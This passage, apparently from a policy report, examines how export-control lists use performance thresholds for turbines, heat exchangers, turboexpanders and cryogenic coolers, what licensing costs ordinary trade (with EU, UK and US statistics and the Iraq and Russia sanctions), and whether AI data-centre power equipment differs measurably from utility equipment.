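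The European Union's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) describes a new note highlighting the control of nickel alloys for "aero, aero-derivative, industrial or marine gas turbine engines". The note belongs to an entry for metal powder with fewer than three non-metallic particles larger than 100 micrometres in every billion. Supplying power stations therefore doesn't exempt a turbine maker from that entry. The 2026 list added technology for developing certain axial compressors, the part of a gas turbine that squeezes the incoming air, if they have specified design features and performance.

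A utility can buy a turbine and replacement blades that no list entry covers. But Wassenaar's technology controls still apply when someone uses production know-how for repairs. The controls exclude documents for replacing damaged units or whole engines, so a power station's own staff can replace a module. A foreign workshop that wants the drawings and processes to rebuild the blades may need a licence.

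Controlling the know-how but not the machine suits a product that many countries buy and few can make. It protects the suppliers' lead but does not reveal where the turbines go. Governments that wanted to find the power supply of an undeclared facility would need to control the turbines rather than the know-how.

### Heat exchangers

A heat exchanger transfers heat between two fluids separated by a wall. Chemical weapons producers need heat exchangers to control reactions and condense vapours. The Australia Group lists heat exchangers and condensers with a heat transfer area of more than 0.15 and less than 20 square metres, but only if all surfaces that touch the chemicals are made of corrosion-resistant materials much like those in the Group's pump entry.

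| Hypothetical heat exchanger | Area | Surfaces that touch the chemicals | Listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coil in a laboratory | 0.1 m² (fails) | Glass | No |
| Unit in a dairy | 15 m² | Stainless steel (fails) | No |
| Condenser in a pesticide plant | 15 m² | Tantalum | Yes |
| Large unit in a chemical works | 200 m² (fails) | Titanium | No |

The largest products in the last row are exempt, whereas bigger or faster versions of nearly every other machine in these lists stay controlled. This upper limit works only because making chemical weapons requires far smaller volumes than making fertiliser or plastic. It exempts equipment sized for heavy industry, which helps ordinary trade, but still controls the sizes that would suit a weapons plant.

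The materials condition applies only to surfaces that touch the chemicals being processed. A condenser with tantalum tubes inside a cheap steel shell is therefore listed if the chemicals flow through the tubes and only cooling water touches the shell. The entry also covers tubes, plates, coils and blocks designed for listed exchangers, because these parts account for most of what a buyer would find hard to make.

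### Turboexpanders and low-temperature coolers

Temperature separates special cooling equipment from ordinary cooling equipment better than capacity does. The laws of thermodynamics set a minimum amount of work for moving heat from a cold place to a warmer one:

work ÷ heat removed = (outside temperature − cold temperature) ÷ cold temperature

Kelvins (K) measure temperature from absolute zero, so 300 K is 27 °C. When the surroundings are at 300 K, a chiller that cools water to 7 °C needs at least 0.07 joules of work for each joule of heat it removes. The minimum rises to 7.6 joules for cooling to 35 K and about 3,000 for cooling to 0.1 K, and real machines need much more. The list entries for coolers rely on the fact that few buyers cool to such low temperatures unless the physics of their work requires it.

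Some reactors use heavy water to make plutonium from natural uranium. Producers can obtain the heavy hydrogen in it by distilling liquid hydrogen, which requires a turboexpander to cool the gas. The 2023 text of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's entry 4.A.3 covers turboexpanders designed for an outlet temperature of 35 K (−238 °C) or less and a throughput of at least 1,000 kilograms of hydrogen an hour.

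Air Products (2019), in a brochure for its Rotoflow range, offers turboexpanders of up to 14,000 kilowatts for plants that separate air into oxygen and nitrogen. They operate down to −200 °C, which is cold enough because air liquefies at about that temperature. Even the largest is therefore unlisted, since the control threshold is −238 °C. The company's line for hydrocarbon plants reaches −270 °C, so whether one of those is listed depends on the model and the gas it handles.

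The entry doesn't distinguish between heavy water plants and plants that liquefy hydrogen as a fuel. Hydrogen liquefies near 20 K, as Kohut, Polak and Tuhovcak point out in *The comparison of turboexpanders working with helium and hydrogen*, and many methods of reaching that temperature require turboexpanders. The throughput condition exempts some small plants. A thousand kilograms an hour is 24 tonnes a day through the expander, but much of that gas circulates without becoming product, so a plant that sells considerably less than 24 tonnes a day could still have a listed machine.

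At their 2025 meeting, the Group's members lowered the entry's range of outlet temperatures to match those at which such machines operate, and added helium, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The lower range should release machines near the old limit from control. The addition of helium brings in turboexpanders from liquefiers that cool their hydrogen with a separate loop of cold helium. The 2023 wording did not cover these turboexpanders because they handle no hydrogen.

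A second entry on the same list covers hydrogen or helium refrigeration units that can cool to 23 K or less and remove more than 150 watts of heat. The units are listed under "equipment for tritium facilities or plants". It is unclear from the text whether a helium refrigerator for a particle accelerator counts as such equipment if it meets both thresholds, so a cautious exporter would assume that it does.

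Governments have listed cryogenic coolers because they are used in quantum computers. The United States listed cryogenic cooling systems and components in 2024 as entry 3A904. The EU listed the same equipment in 2025 as entry 3A504, in the same update that added an entry for quantum computers. The UK followed in November 2025, when it replaced its national controls on emerging technologies with a 500 series aligned with the EU's. The Export Control Joint Unit announced the legislation in *NTE 2025/30* (2025).

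The EU and US entries have two parts. One covers systems rated to provide at least 600 microwatts of cooling at 0.1 K or below for more than 48 hours. The other covers two-stage pulse tube coolers, a type with no moving parts at the cold end, if they can stay below 4 K and provide at least 1.5 watts at 4.2 K or below.

The most common kind of quantum computer uses superconducting circuits that work only at a few hundredths of a kelvin, and every cable into the machine carries in some heat. A computer with more circuits needs more cooling power, so the threshold of 600 microwatts, though far less than the heat from a small torch bulb, leaves out many smaller research refrigerators. The 48-hour condition leaves out coolers that work in a single burst and then have to recharge. Naming the pulse tube type helps hospitals, because their MRI scanners mostly use another kind of cooler to reach similar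 temperatures.

Neither part of the entry mentions quantum computers, but the entry controls the refrigerators they need, whatever the buyer's purpose. This works because almost nothing else has to be kept so cold. Some physicists who search for dark matter need the same refrigerators and have to apply for the same licences, but they are few. AI chips don't need such refrigerators, because they run hotter than the room around them and water at ordinary temperatures can cool them.

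### Could any of these entries work on size alone?

Every entry described here relies on an extreme value, an unusual material or a design purpose. Most also have a condition on size or capacity, so one way to test the pattern is to keep only that condition and consider what applications a licensing office would then receive.

| Entry | Size or capacity condition | What would join the list if only that condition remained |
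|---|---|---|
| Direct-current supplies | 100 V and 500 A, or 20 kV and 1 A | Smelter rectifiers and converter stations |
| Pulse capacitors (first set) | More than 10 joules | Capacitors for steadying the grid |
| EU power semiconductors | More than 5,000 V and 1 A | Silicon switches for power lines |
| Rechargeable cells | None | Not applicable |
| Marine gas turbines | 24,245 kW | Turbines for most large gas-fired power stations |
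| Turbine technology and alloy powder | None | Not applicable |
| Heat exchangers | 0.15 to 20 m² | Units in dairies, breweries and heating systems |
| Turboexpanders (2023 text) | 1,000 kg of hydrogen an hour | Warmer expanders in refineries and chemical plants |
| Refrigeration units for tritium plants | More than 150 W | Air conditioners and shop freezers |
| Coolers for quantum computers | 600 microwatts or 1.5 W | Nearly every refrigerator in the world |

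In every row with a size condition, the additions would be ordinary goods, usually more numerous than the listed ones. The size condition in these entries only excludes products too small to be useful, after another condition has already excluded the common ones.

The NSG's list has one near-exception to this pattern, although it is neither power nor cooling equipment. Entry 3.B.1 covers electrolytic cells that can produce more than 250 grams of fluorine an hour, with no further condition. A capacity threshold is enough here because very few companies make fluorine, so specifying this type of machine already limits the control to a small number of users. The American rule on industrial pumps for North Korea is based on size, but it applies only to that country.

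The stability condition for direct-current supplies is the weakest fit. If modern supplies routinely reach 0.1% stability, 3.A.5 is becoming an entry based on voltage and current alone, and the NSG's members would need to tighten the stability figure to keep industrial supplies out.

Limits set as ratios are harder to evade than limits on total output. A buyer can get round a limit on total output by ordering several smaller units. For example, five 400 A supplies can feed a magnet together, though none of them meets 3.A.5 alone. Dividing an order doesn't change a ratio, because half a battery stores as much energy per kilogram as a whole one. The cell entry uses energy per kilogram, and the European Union's *EU list of dual use items* (2025) similarly sets a condition of more than 80 watts of average output per kilogram for some microwave amplifiers. But a ratio also ignores the size of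 the buyer's project, so it would distinguish a large AI facility from a factory only if the facility's equipment were unusually compact or light for its power.

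## What control costs ordinary trade

If an entry relied on size alone, exporters would need licences for smelter rectifiers, shop freezers and many other ordinary goods. The harm would depend on how much work and delay a licence causes an exporter, and on how often a general licence can replace it. Governments publish enough figures on the existing lists to estimate this roughly. The harm from controlling whole classes of electrical equipment, without performance limits, is easier to see in the UN sanctions on Iraq before 2003 and the Western sanctions on Russia since 2022.

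### How a licence application runs

Suppose a British company wants to sell a listed vacuum pump to an Indian factory that coats glass. The company applies to the Export Control Joint Unit, which combines staff from three ministries. According to the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026), the application must name the user and the intended use. It must also include enough technical detail for officials to tell whether the pump is on the list.

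The Department for Business and Trade sorts the application first. An intelligence team runs additional checks, and a technical team confirms the pump's classification. The department then asks other ministries for advice. The Foreign Office considers whether the buyer might divert the pump to someone else, and the Ministry of Defence looks at the military and technical risks. Because the pump is on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, the energy ministry also obtains any documents that Britain needs from the Indian government. If an adviser recommends refusal, the ministries meet to discuss the case. The Department for Business and Trade then issues or refuses the licence, and the company can appeal against a refusal.

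The American procedure is similar. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* explains that the Commerce Department can refer an application to other agencies, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee and, if necessary, to a more senior one.

Officials may also ask the exporter for more information. The UK government's *Strategic export controls*, a guide to the British statistics, states that published processing times exclude the days spent waiting for the answer. In these cases, the exporter and the customer wait longer than the official figure shows.

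An individual licence normally covers one exporter and one buyer. If a second Indian factory orders the same pump, the exporter has to apply again.

### How general licences reduce the work

The EU's most important general licence, EU001, covers exports to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Liechtenstein, the UK and the US. It leaves out some entries on the EU list, but an exporter who meets its conditions can ship the rest without approval for each sale. A German company with an order for a listed frequency converter from a Canadian mould maker can therefore ship it as soon as it is ready, though the company must register with its national authority or notify it.

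National general licences, such as Germany's for frequency converters, can reach further, because officials can choose the destinations with particular products in mind. Britain's are called open general export licences. The UK government recorded 1,192 registrations for them in 2025 and 14,849 applications for individual licences. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a company that registers once can ship under the licence many times.

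The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) shows how much work general licences save. Of the 133,470 authorisations and notifications it counts for 2024, 89,388 came under EU general licences, 99% of them under EU001, and 23,406 came under national general licences. Only 18,549 were individual licences.

General licences covered about 85% of the transactions but only about 13% of their value. The average transaction was worth roughly €100,000 under an EU general licence, and the average individual licence was worth about €1.3 million. This comparison is rough, because an individual licence can cover several shipments and member states report the use of general licences voluntarily. It still suggests that general licences mostly help with small, frequent sales, for which a fixed amount of paperwork would matter most.

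Large companies can also use a global licence, which lets one exporter send listed goods to several destinations. These licences made up 47% of the authorised value. To qualify, the exporter needs an internal compliance programme, which a small pump maker may be unable to afford.

General licences are limited mainly by geography. EU001 covers rich allies, but many buyers of industrial equipment are elsewhere. China alone accounted for €9.6 billion of individual licences in 2024, or 36% of their total value, and South Korea and India were also among the five largest destinations. If the EU listed a type of transformer, a utility in Canada would be little affected, while one in India or Brazil would depend on individual licences, global licences held by its suppliers, or a new general licence.

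### How much trade the lists affect

The Commission puts authorised dual-use trade in 2024 at €77.6 billion, or 3% of the EU's goods exports to the rest of the world. Companies may have shipped less, because global licences often contain estimated or open-ended values. The EU list has more than 1,800 items, but 97% of the EU's exports by value needed no authorisation, partly because of performance thresholds.

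The data on industrial equipment are incomplete. The nearest category is "materials processing", which includes machine tools, vacuum pumps, pressure transducers and chemical plant, but not frequency converters, which the EU classifies as electronics. Materials processing received 5,891 individual authorisations in 2024, 27% of the total and more than any other category. It also made up 19% of global authorisations.

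Materials processing made up a much smaller share of licences by value than by number. The three largest categories of individual licences by value were nuclear goods, telecommunications and aerospace, and aerospace, the third, came to €4.6 billion. Materials processing must have been worth less, so its average licence covered less than €800,000. Makers of industrial equipment thus apply often and for fairly modest sales. Under general licences, materials processing came to only €0.3 billion.

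| | EU, 2024 | UK, 2025 | US, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods covered | Dual-use | Military and dual-use | Mainly dual-use |
| Individual cases | 18,549 licences issued | 10,921 decisions | About 30,500 applications processed |
| Outcome | 487 refusals | 501 refusals (5%) | 85% approved in fiscal 2023 |
| Time taken | Not reported | 92% within 60 working days (early 2026, new computer system) | 62 days on average |

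The British decisions and times come from the UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary*. The American figures for 2025 come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The approval rate comes from Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). The other 15% includes both refusals and applications the bureau returned without a decision.

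The total value of export licences is a poor guide to the number of businesses affected. British individual licences were worth £143 billion in 2024, about twice as much as in 2023. But according to the law firm Cooley's summary of the official data, *UK Government Unveils 2024 Export Control Trends* (2025), 54 licences for a single exporter of information security products accounted for £46.9 billion of this.

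### What refusal rates leave out

Low refusal rates, which governments often cite as evidence that controls do little harm to trade, show that officials let most applicants go ahead. The rates depend heavily on the denominator. The EU's 487 refusals come to 2.6% of individual decisions, if all the refusals concerned individual licences, and to less than 0.4% when the Commission's total for general licences is included.

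A low refusal rate can also have very different explanations. Most buyers may be harmless, as the designers of the lists intended. Exporters may avoid applying for sales they expect officials to refuse. Or officials may be approving sales they should stop. For example, employees of MKS Shanghai obtained licences in the names of false end-users, and each of those licences counted as an approval.

Refusal rates also don't measure the losses from delay when an application succeeds. A factory that receives its pump three months late loses three months' use of it, and may order from another country next time. Some applicants never get a decision. Britain received 14,849 applications for individual licences in 2025 but made 10,921 decisions. Some of the difference will be cases still open at the end of the year. In other cases the exporter withdrew, or officials found after several weeks that the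 product needed no licence.

Companies also have to work out whether to apply for a licence. American officials answered 35,516 phone and email enquiries in fiscal 2025, more than the licence applications they processed in the calendar year. An entry with clear measurements reduces this work because an engineer can check them against a data sheet, while an entry that depends on what "energy conversion" or "principal element" means will produce more enquiries.

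Delay is probably the largest burden on trade that refusal rates don't measure. Britain aims to complete 70% of individual applications within 20 working days and 99% within 60. According to the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024*, officials met the 20-day limit in 60% of cases in 2024, up from 52% in 2023.

The average wait for an American licence rose from 38 days in fiscal 2023, when the bureau processed nearly 38,000 applications, to 62 days in 2025, when it processed about a fifth fewer. The bureau points out that 62 days is well within the 90-day statutory benchmark, and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed licence reviews.

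Its critics describe worse delays, which the average conceals. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites reports that officials are holding routine applications indefinitely. In a survey by the US-China Business Council (2026), companies reported applications pending for one to two years, although 56% said that similar ones used to take one to three months. Both sources have an interest in the dispute, and the Council's members trade with China, the country that American controls target most. Still, the average could hide such delays because it leaves out applications that haven't been processed. If officials set the hardest cases aside, the published figure can improve while the backlog grows.

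MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reports that the Commission held a public consultation, which closed in October, on whether the EU's dual-use regulation is still fit for purpose and how to reduce the burden on business.

### Electricity equipment in Iraq

The UN imposed a comprehensive embargo on Iraq in 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. From December 1996, the oil-for-food programme let Iraq sell oil and spend part of the revenue on civilian goods. Suppliers sent their contracts to the UN, and a committee of Security Council members reviewed most of them. Any member could put a contract on hold, for example because it wanted technical details or because the goods might have a military use. A hold did not reject the contract, but it could last indefinitely.

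The UN already had a list of dual-use items that suppliers had to notify, but committee members could place a hold on any item. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to paragraph 5 of resolution 1302 (2000)* (2000) describes 171 applications, worth $486 million, in which UN experts had found no listed items but the committee disagreed. In many other cases, suppliers appeared to have answered the questions put to them, but the holds stayed in place without explanation.

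By 31 October 2000, the committee had put 1,293 applications worth $2.31 billion on hold. Electricity was the worst-affected sector, with 188 contracts worth $871 million, or 37% of the value of all holds. The UN estimated that these contracts, once released and fully carried out, would add 1,443 megawatts to the grid.

In August 2000, Iraq's electricity supply fell 1,800 megawatts short of demand, and large areas outside Baghdad had no electricity for up to 18 hours a day. The Mussaiyab power station shut down completely that month, which removed 600 megawatts, or 17% of the country's production. The grid's frequency fell to 48.75 Hz, well below the normal 50 Hz. Losing another 100 megawatts could have caused the whole system to fail.

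Much of the equipment on hold was for control, communication and protection. These items cost less than turbines, but a grid can't run safely without them, so a hold on one contract reduced the value of others that the committee had approved. The railways had the same problem. Generators and track fasteners arrived, but the machines for packing ballast under the track and most of the signalling equipment remained on hold.

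The holds were not the only reason for the power cuts. Bombing in 1991 had damaged much of the system, and drought reduced the output of hydroelectric plants. The Iraqi government was slow to submit contracts, and its central bank had failed to send payment instructions for about 600 approved applications in all sectors, worth $1.1 billion. Even if the committee had released the electricity contracts immediately, Iraq would have had no extra power from them until suppliers had made, delivered and installed the equipment. The holds were therefore delaying 1,443 megawatts, but Iraq would not necessarily have had all of that power that summer without them. The Secretary-General attributed the difficulty of stabilising the supply mostly to the holds, but he was also pressing the committee to lift them.

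Committee members had reason to be cautious because Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme behind purchases of ordinary industrial goods. They still released 507 applications, worth $870 million, on condition that UN observers checked how Iraq used the goods. In May 2001 the committee also approved a list of 100 electricity items that UN staff could clear themselves (UN News, *Iraq sanctions committee designates electricity-related items for quick approval*, 2001).

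### The Goods Review List

Anything not on the list of approved items could still be put on hold. In November 2001 the Security Council agreed to reverse this approach and approved a proposed Goods Review List, which would name the goods that needed the committee's attention and let the rest through (United Nations, *Security Council Extends Iraq ‘Oil-for-Food’ Programme for Six Months*, 2001). The Council put a revised version into effect through resolution 1409 in May 2002.

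Under the new procedure, UN weapons inspectors and the IAEA compared each application with the list. If they found no listed or military goods, UN staff approved the application without asking the committee. If they found a listed item, the supplier could ask for approval of the other goods while the committee considered the listed one. The committee could also approve listed goods on condition that observers verified their use.

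*Goods review list* (Cunningham, 2002), in the version that the American deputy ambassador to the UN circulated that month, is about 300 pages long. Many of its entries use the same control parameters as the regimes' lists. The table compares some of its entries for corrosion-resistant equipment with the Australia Group's current ones, in the same units.

| Equipment | Australia Group | Goods Review List |
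|---|---|---|
| Heat exchangers | More than 0.15 and less than 20 m² | 0.03 m² or more |
| Pumps with multiple seals or no shaft seal | More than 0.6 m³ an hour | 0.6 m³ an hour or more |
| Vacuum pumps | More than 5 m³ an hour | More than 4.8 m³ an hour |

The two lists have almost identical thresholds for pumps, but the Iraq list's entry for heat exchangers was much wider, because it started at a fifth of the size and had no upper limit. An order from a chemical works in Iraq for a titanium heat exchanger of 200 square metres would have needed a review. Both lists exempt a stainless-steel unit for a dairy. Even a list written for a country under embargo could exempt much ordinary trade by specifying materials.

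In June 2002, the UN began to reassess 2,202 applications that had been put on hold, worth more than $5.4 billion. By the end of October, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to paragraphs 7 and 8* (2002), inspectors had examined 1,847 held applications and found no listed goods in 760, worth just over $1 billion. The goods that UN staff then approved included generators and pumps. Another 83 applications contained listed goods, so about 90% of the applications that the inspectors could settle contained nothing on the new list.

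That percentage probably overstates the error in the old system, because the settled cases were likely the simpler ones. Inspectors had asked for more information about 1,006 applications, worth $3.33 billion, or about 70% of the value they examined. An entry with a threshold is useful only if the supplier states the relevant figure, and many of the contracts evidently omitted it. The new list moved much of the work from diplomats to suppliers and technical staff.

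Only 3.3% of all the applications that inspectors had reviewed contained listed goods, mostly heavy vehicles. The committee also agreed that 5,888 common items could skip even the inspectors' check.

Iraq's electricity supply improved too. The centre and south had 900 megawatts more in 2002 than in 2001, and Baghdad had no planned power cuts at the summer peak. The Goods Review List can explain little of this improvement, because the UN only began to register applications under it in July. Most of the new capacity must have come from equipment that the committee had approved earlier.

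By then a shortage of money had become the bigger constraint. Iraq's oil exports had fallen from more than 2 million barrels a day in 2000 to less than 1 million, and 171 approved electricity contracts worth $560 million had no funding.

Members kept arguing over the list itself. When the Council revised it in December 2002, Syria complained that the negotiations had left too little time to examine such a technical text, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adjusts List of Restricted Goods, Procedures of Iraq ‘Oil-for-Food’ Programme* (2002). The invasion of Iraq began three months later, before the procedure could be tested over a normal year.

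### Customs codes and the sanctions on Russia

The EU's sanctions on Russia cover two groups of industrial goods. The first is everything on the EU's dual-use list. The National Law Review explains that adding an item to that list automatically bans its export to Russia, with some exceptions. High-voltage silicon carbide switches, for example, have been banned since 20 November 2026.

The second group is mostly goods that no regime lists. Since 2022 the EU and its allies have banned many of these, including transformers, generators and turbines, by customs code. The United States went furthest, extending its licence requirement for Russia in May 2023 to every product in the three tariff chapters that cover machinery, electrical equipment and instruments. Its policy is to refuse most applications.

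A sanctions list can cover all the goods under a product code or only some of them. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2023/1529* (2026), which restricts exports to Iran because of its military support for Russia, does both. It defines the prefix "ex" before a code to mean that the sanctions apply only to goods under that code that also match a written description.

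Static converters appear in the Iran list under code 8504 40, without the prefix "ex", so the listing covers laptop chargers, solar inverters, backup power supplies for hospitals and the drives that run water pumps. A converter capped at 599 Hz, which its maker can sell to most countries without a licence, is therefore treated the same as one that reaches 2,000 Hz. Milling machines appear as "ex 8459 61" and similar codes. For one group of them, the description covers only machines with a positioning accuracy better than 15 µm, measured by a standard test. This is in effect a control-list entry with a customs number, so officials applying it have to check accuracy as they would for a licence.

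Banning whole customs codes works well for an embargo. Exporters already have to put a code on the customs declaration, and the first six digits are the same in nearly all countries. A customs officer, bank or shipping company can check the code against a list in seconds, without a data sheet or an engineer. Investigators can use the same codes to look for suspicious changes in trade through third countries. The ban has no technical threshold, so manufacturers can't avoid it by selling a version that falls below one. If the ban also stops a harmless charger, the government loses little, because the embargo is meant to reduce trade.

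These advantages mostly disappear for selective licensing. A government that wants to review sales of a few unusual machines would have to review sales of every machine with the same code. Licensed five-axis machine tools made up 2.5% of American exports under their codes in 2007, so licensing everything under those codes would have covered up to forty times as much trade by value, and most of the extra applications would have been for ordinary machines.

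Some codes do include a measurement. Oil-filled transformers fall into three codes by power rating, and the highest starts at 10,000 kilovolt-amperes. That is roughly enough for a small town, so the top code covers most of the large transformers utilities buy. A licensing authority can't move the boundary without writing a separate description, which would again be an "ex" entry.

Customs codes can still support a list that uses performance limits. HSCIQ's *2026 EU Export Measures Table*, a commercial guide to the EU's tariff data, shows that some customs codes for machine-tool parts trigger a dual-use check for every destination outside the EU. The exporter must then enter either a licence number or a code declaring that the goods are not on the control list. The part's performance, not its customs code, determines whether it needs a licence. For Russia, the same customs codes also carry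 a separate restriction with its own exemptions.

### Embargoes and licences compared

Neither embargo can be used to predict what would happen if the regimes listed a type of transformer. Governments banned transformer exports to Russia to weaken Russian industry, so they made the ban broad on purpose. Any damage to Russian factories and utilities comes from being refused transformers, whereas regime members approve most applications to export listed goods.

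Iraq is a closer comparison, because the oil-for-food programme was supposed to let civilian goods through. The holds on electrical equipment were partly a failure to separate those goods from the rest. But the conditions were much harsher than under an export control regime. Iraq could not turn to a supplier outside the system, and there were no general licences for trusted buyers. A single committee member could block a sale that all the others supported, whereas under the NSG or Wassenaar each government decides on its own exports.

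The most relevant part of Iraq's experience for licensing is how delay affected large projects. A substation or a power plant needs equipment from many suppliers, and a missing relay can keep a finished transformer idle. If an entry covered several components of such a project, and each needed its own licence application, the slowest decision would determine when the project could start, even if officials approved every application.

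Supporters of a wide entry could answer that general licences would cover ordinary buyers. The EU's figures support this argument for exports to Canada or Japan. It is weaker for countries that build new grids quickly but are not covered by a general licence, and it depends on governments continuing to license as permissively as they do now.

That assumption is the weakest part of the case. Listing gives a government the legal power to delay a sale, and a later government can use that power more strictly without changing the entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security now presents ending the "rubber-stamping" of applications as an achievement. Its remark concerned sales to blacklisted companies, but exporters of chips to allies faced delays too, waiting an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to figures the American semiconductor industry collected from its members. An exclusion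 note or a high threshold protects ordinary trade more reliably than a promise to approve it, because a product outside the entry doesn't have to wait for approval unless a catch-all control or a sanction applies.

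## Power equipment for AI facilities

A threshold can exempt ordinary trade in grid equipment only if AI facilities buy equipment with some measurable property that utilities, factories and hospitals don't need. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is a good place to look for one because its power supply is unusually well documented. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), which uses satellite images, permits and company announcements, estimated in March 2026 that the site could supply 421 megawatts to its computers. The developer, Crusoe, plans a total of about 1,200 megawatts, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*.

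Public accounts of Abilene name its turbines but give few details of the electrical equipment between the substation and the chips. The designs that the chipmaker Nvidia publishes for its customers are the best guide to that equipment. Huntington and Tu's *800 VDC Architecture* describes both the current standard and its planned successors.

### From the grid to the chip

The Texas transmission grid runs mostly at 138 or 345 kilovolts. The substation at Stargate's Abilene data center could initially supply 200 megawatts, and Best of AI's *An on-site natural gas plant will help power Stargate's first data center* reports plans to enlarge it fivefold. At a site like this, large transformers lower the voltage to a medium level, often 34.5 kilovolts. Switchgear, a set of switches and circuit breakers, then divides the supply among the buildings and cuts off any circuit that develops a fault.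 Smaller transformers lower the voltage again, to 480 volts.

Uninterruptible power supplies (UPS) provide battery power after a power cut until backup generation starts. Cables then carry alternating current to the racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. Power shelves in each rack convert it to direct current at 54 volts, and small converters beside each chip reduce that to about 1 volt. The first generation of Nvidia's rack design draws up to 145 kilowatts, so 421 megawatts would supply about 2,900 such racks.

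The table summarises each stage. The ratings of the small transformers and the UPS are typical industry sizes, not Abilene's own.

| Stage | Rating in an AI facility | Who else buys it | Measurable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | Often 100 MVA or more each | Utilities, power stations, smelters | None |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | 34.5 kV | Wind farms, utilities, factories | None |
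| Small transformers | About 3 MVA, 480 V output | Hospitals, office towers, factories | None |
| On-site gas turbines | 35 to 37 MW each at Abilene | Utilities, oil and gas companies, shipbuilders | None |
| UPS | 1 to 2 MW | Hospitals, chip factories, airports | None |
| Backup batteries in racks | 20 kW for 60 seconds | Few buyers in this form, but hybrid cars use similar cells | High power for the energy stored |
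| Rack power shelves | 110 kW at 54 V | Supercomputer centres, and telecoms companies at lower power | High power for their size |

### Large transformers

A transformer's rating in megavolt-amperes (MVA) is the power it can carry continuously. A 1,200-megawatt facility might use five transformers of 300 MVA each. Hospitals and most factories don't need transformers this large, so a high threshold would exempt them. But it would still cover utilities, which buy transformers of the same size to supply cities, and power stations, which use similar ones to raise the voltage of their output.

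A transformer's voltage rating depends on the local grid, so it doesn't distinguish AI facilities from other buyers either. An AI facility and a city that draw power from the same 345-kilovolt line both need transformers with a 345-kilovolt winding.

A transformer's impedance limits the current that flows in a short circuit. Engineers measure it by short-circuiting the output and raising the input voltage until the rated current flows. The voltage this takes, as a percentage of the normal voltage, is the impedance. If the grid behind the transformer is strong, then:

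fault current = rated current ÷ impedance

A 100 MVA transformer with a 34.5-kilovolt output has a rated current of about 1,670 amperes. At 8% impedance, a short circuit at its output draws about 21,000 amperes, and at 16% it draws half as much. Buyers choose an impedance that keeps the fault current within what their circuit breakers can interrupt. An inspector could therefore infer something about the neighbouring switchgear from the impedance, but could not use it to determine what the electricity is for.

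A transformer's cooling class describes how it gets rid of heat. Most large units circulate oil, with or without pumps and fans. An AI facility's heavy load might justify extra fans, but smelters and power stations also run at high output day and night. Dry transformers contain no oil, which reduces the fire risk indoors, so hospitals and tall office buildings use them too. Hitachi Energy's data-centre orders in India included both types, according to Business Standard's *Healthy order inflows, margin expansion brighten outlook for Hitachi Energy*.

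AI developers tend to be in more of a hurry than utilities. Large operators often want a facility within six months, according to *Not just Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail. But urgency is not a measurable property of a transformer, and some utilities are hurrying too. In *Electric grid transformer delays show no sign of easing*, McDonnell (2026) reports that the German utility E.ON signed a $700 million deal with Hitachi Energy that supports new factory capacity. Technology companies are increasingly willing to accept standard designs. By contrast, pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) notes that manufacturers often have to design transformers for a particular project. An AI developer's transformer may therefore be closer to a standard design than a utility's.

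Long waiting times for large transformers weaken the objection that licensing would delay delivery. Hitachi Energy quotes waits of up to 40 months, according to S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026). An exporter could apply for a licence while the factory builds the transformer, so a review of two or three months need not add to the wait. The buyer would still have to commit money before knowing whether the government will approve the sale. Licensing would do more harm to emergency replacements, which utilities take from stock. According to the same article, the war in Ukraine has reportedly destroyed 7,000 transformers.

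### Switchgear

Medium-voltage switchgear has ratings for voltage, for the current it carries continuously and for the fault current it can interrupt. The first two give the power that one circuit can carry:

power = √3 × voltage × current

A 34.5-kilovolt circuit at 2,000 amperes carries about 120 MVA, so a 1,200-megawatt AI facility needs at least eleven. American wind farms commonly collect their output at 34.5 kilovolts, and a 120-megawatt wind farm could use one such circuit. The AI facility's order differs only in the number of circuits, and its developer can divide that order among several suppliers.

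At higher voltages, some buyers choose gas-insulated switchgear, which takes up much less space because its conductors are sealed in a gas that insulates better than air. Hitachi Energy's Indian data-centre orders included 230-kilovolt and 33-kilovolt equipment of this type. Utilities also use it in city substations, where land is expensive, so choosing compact switchgear does not indicate an AI facility.

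SolarQuarter's *Wood Mackenzie Report Shows Rapid Surge in US Data Centre Power Infrastructure* (2026) reports that American data centres' demand for this switchgear should grow about as fast as their demand for other electrical equipment. Its major makers are based in Germany, France, Switzerland, Japan, South Korea, China and the United States. A licence requirement in the Wassenaar countries would leave Chinese suppliers free to sell the switchgear.

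### The data-centre share of demand

The data-centre share of demand varies greatly with the product and country.

| Measure | Data-centre share |
|---|---|
| World electricity use in 2030 (IEA forecast) | About 3% |
| Siemens Energy's undelivered orders, November 2026 | 9.1% by value |
| GE Vernova's customers for gas generation, autumn 2026 | About 20% by number |
| US power equipment market in 2030 (Wood Mackenzie forecast) | 40% |

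The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). S&P Global Market Intelligence expects 1,587 terawatt-hours, according to Zheng's *Role as transformer producer enhanced* (2026). The higher forecast would be about 5% of the IEA's estimate of total electricity demand.

Data centres account for a larger share of equipment orders than of electricity use because they are growing quickly, while many utilities already own most of the equipment they need. TASR's *Zisk koncernu Siemens Energy sa viac ako zdvojnásobil* (2026) reports that data centres account for about €15 billion of Siemens Energy's €164 billion of undelivered orders. The 40% figure, in E&E News' *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B*, is for the United States, the centre of the AI boom, and even there most of the equipment would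 go to other buyers. All these figures also include data centres that do little AI work.

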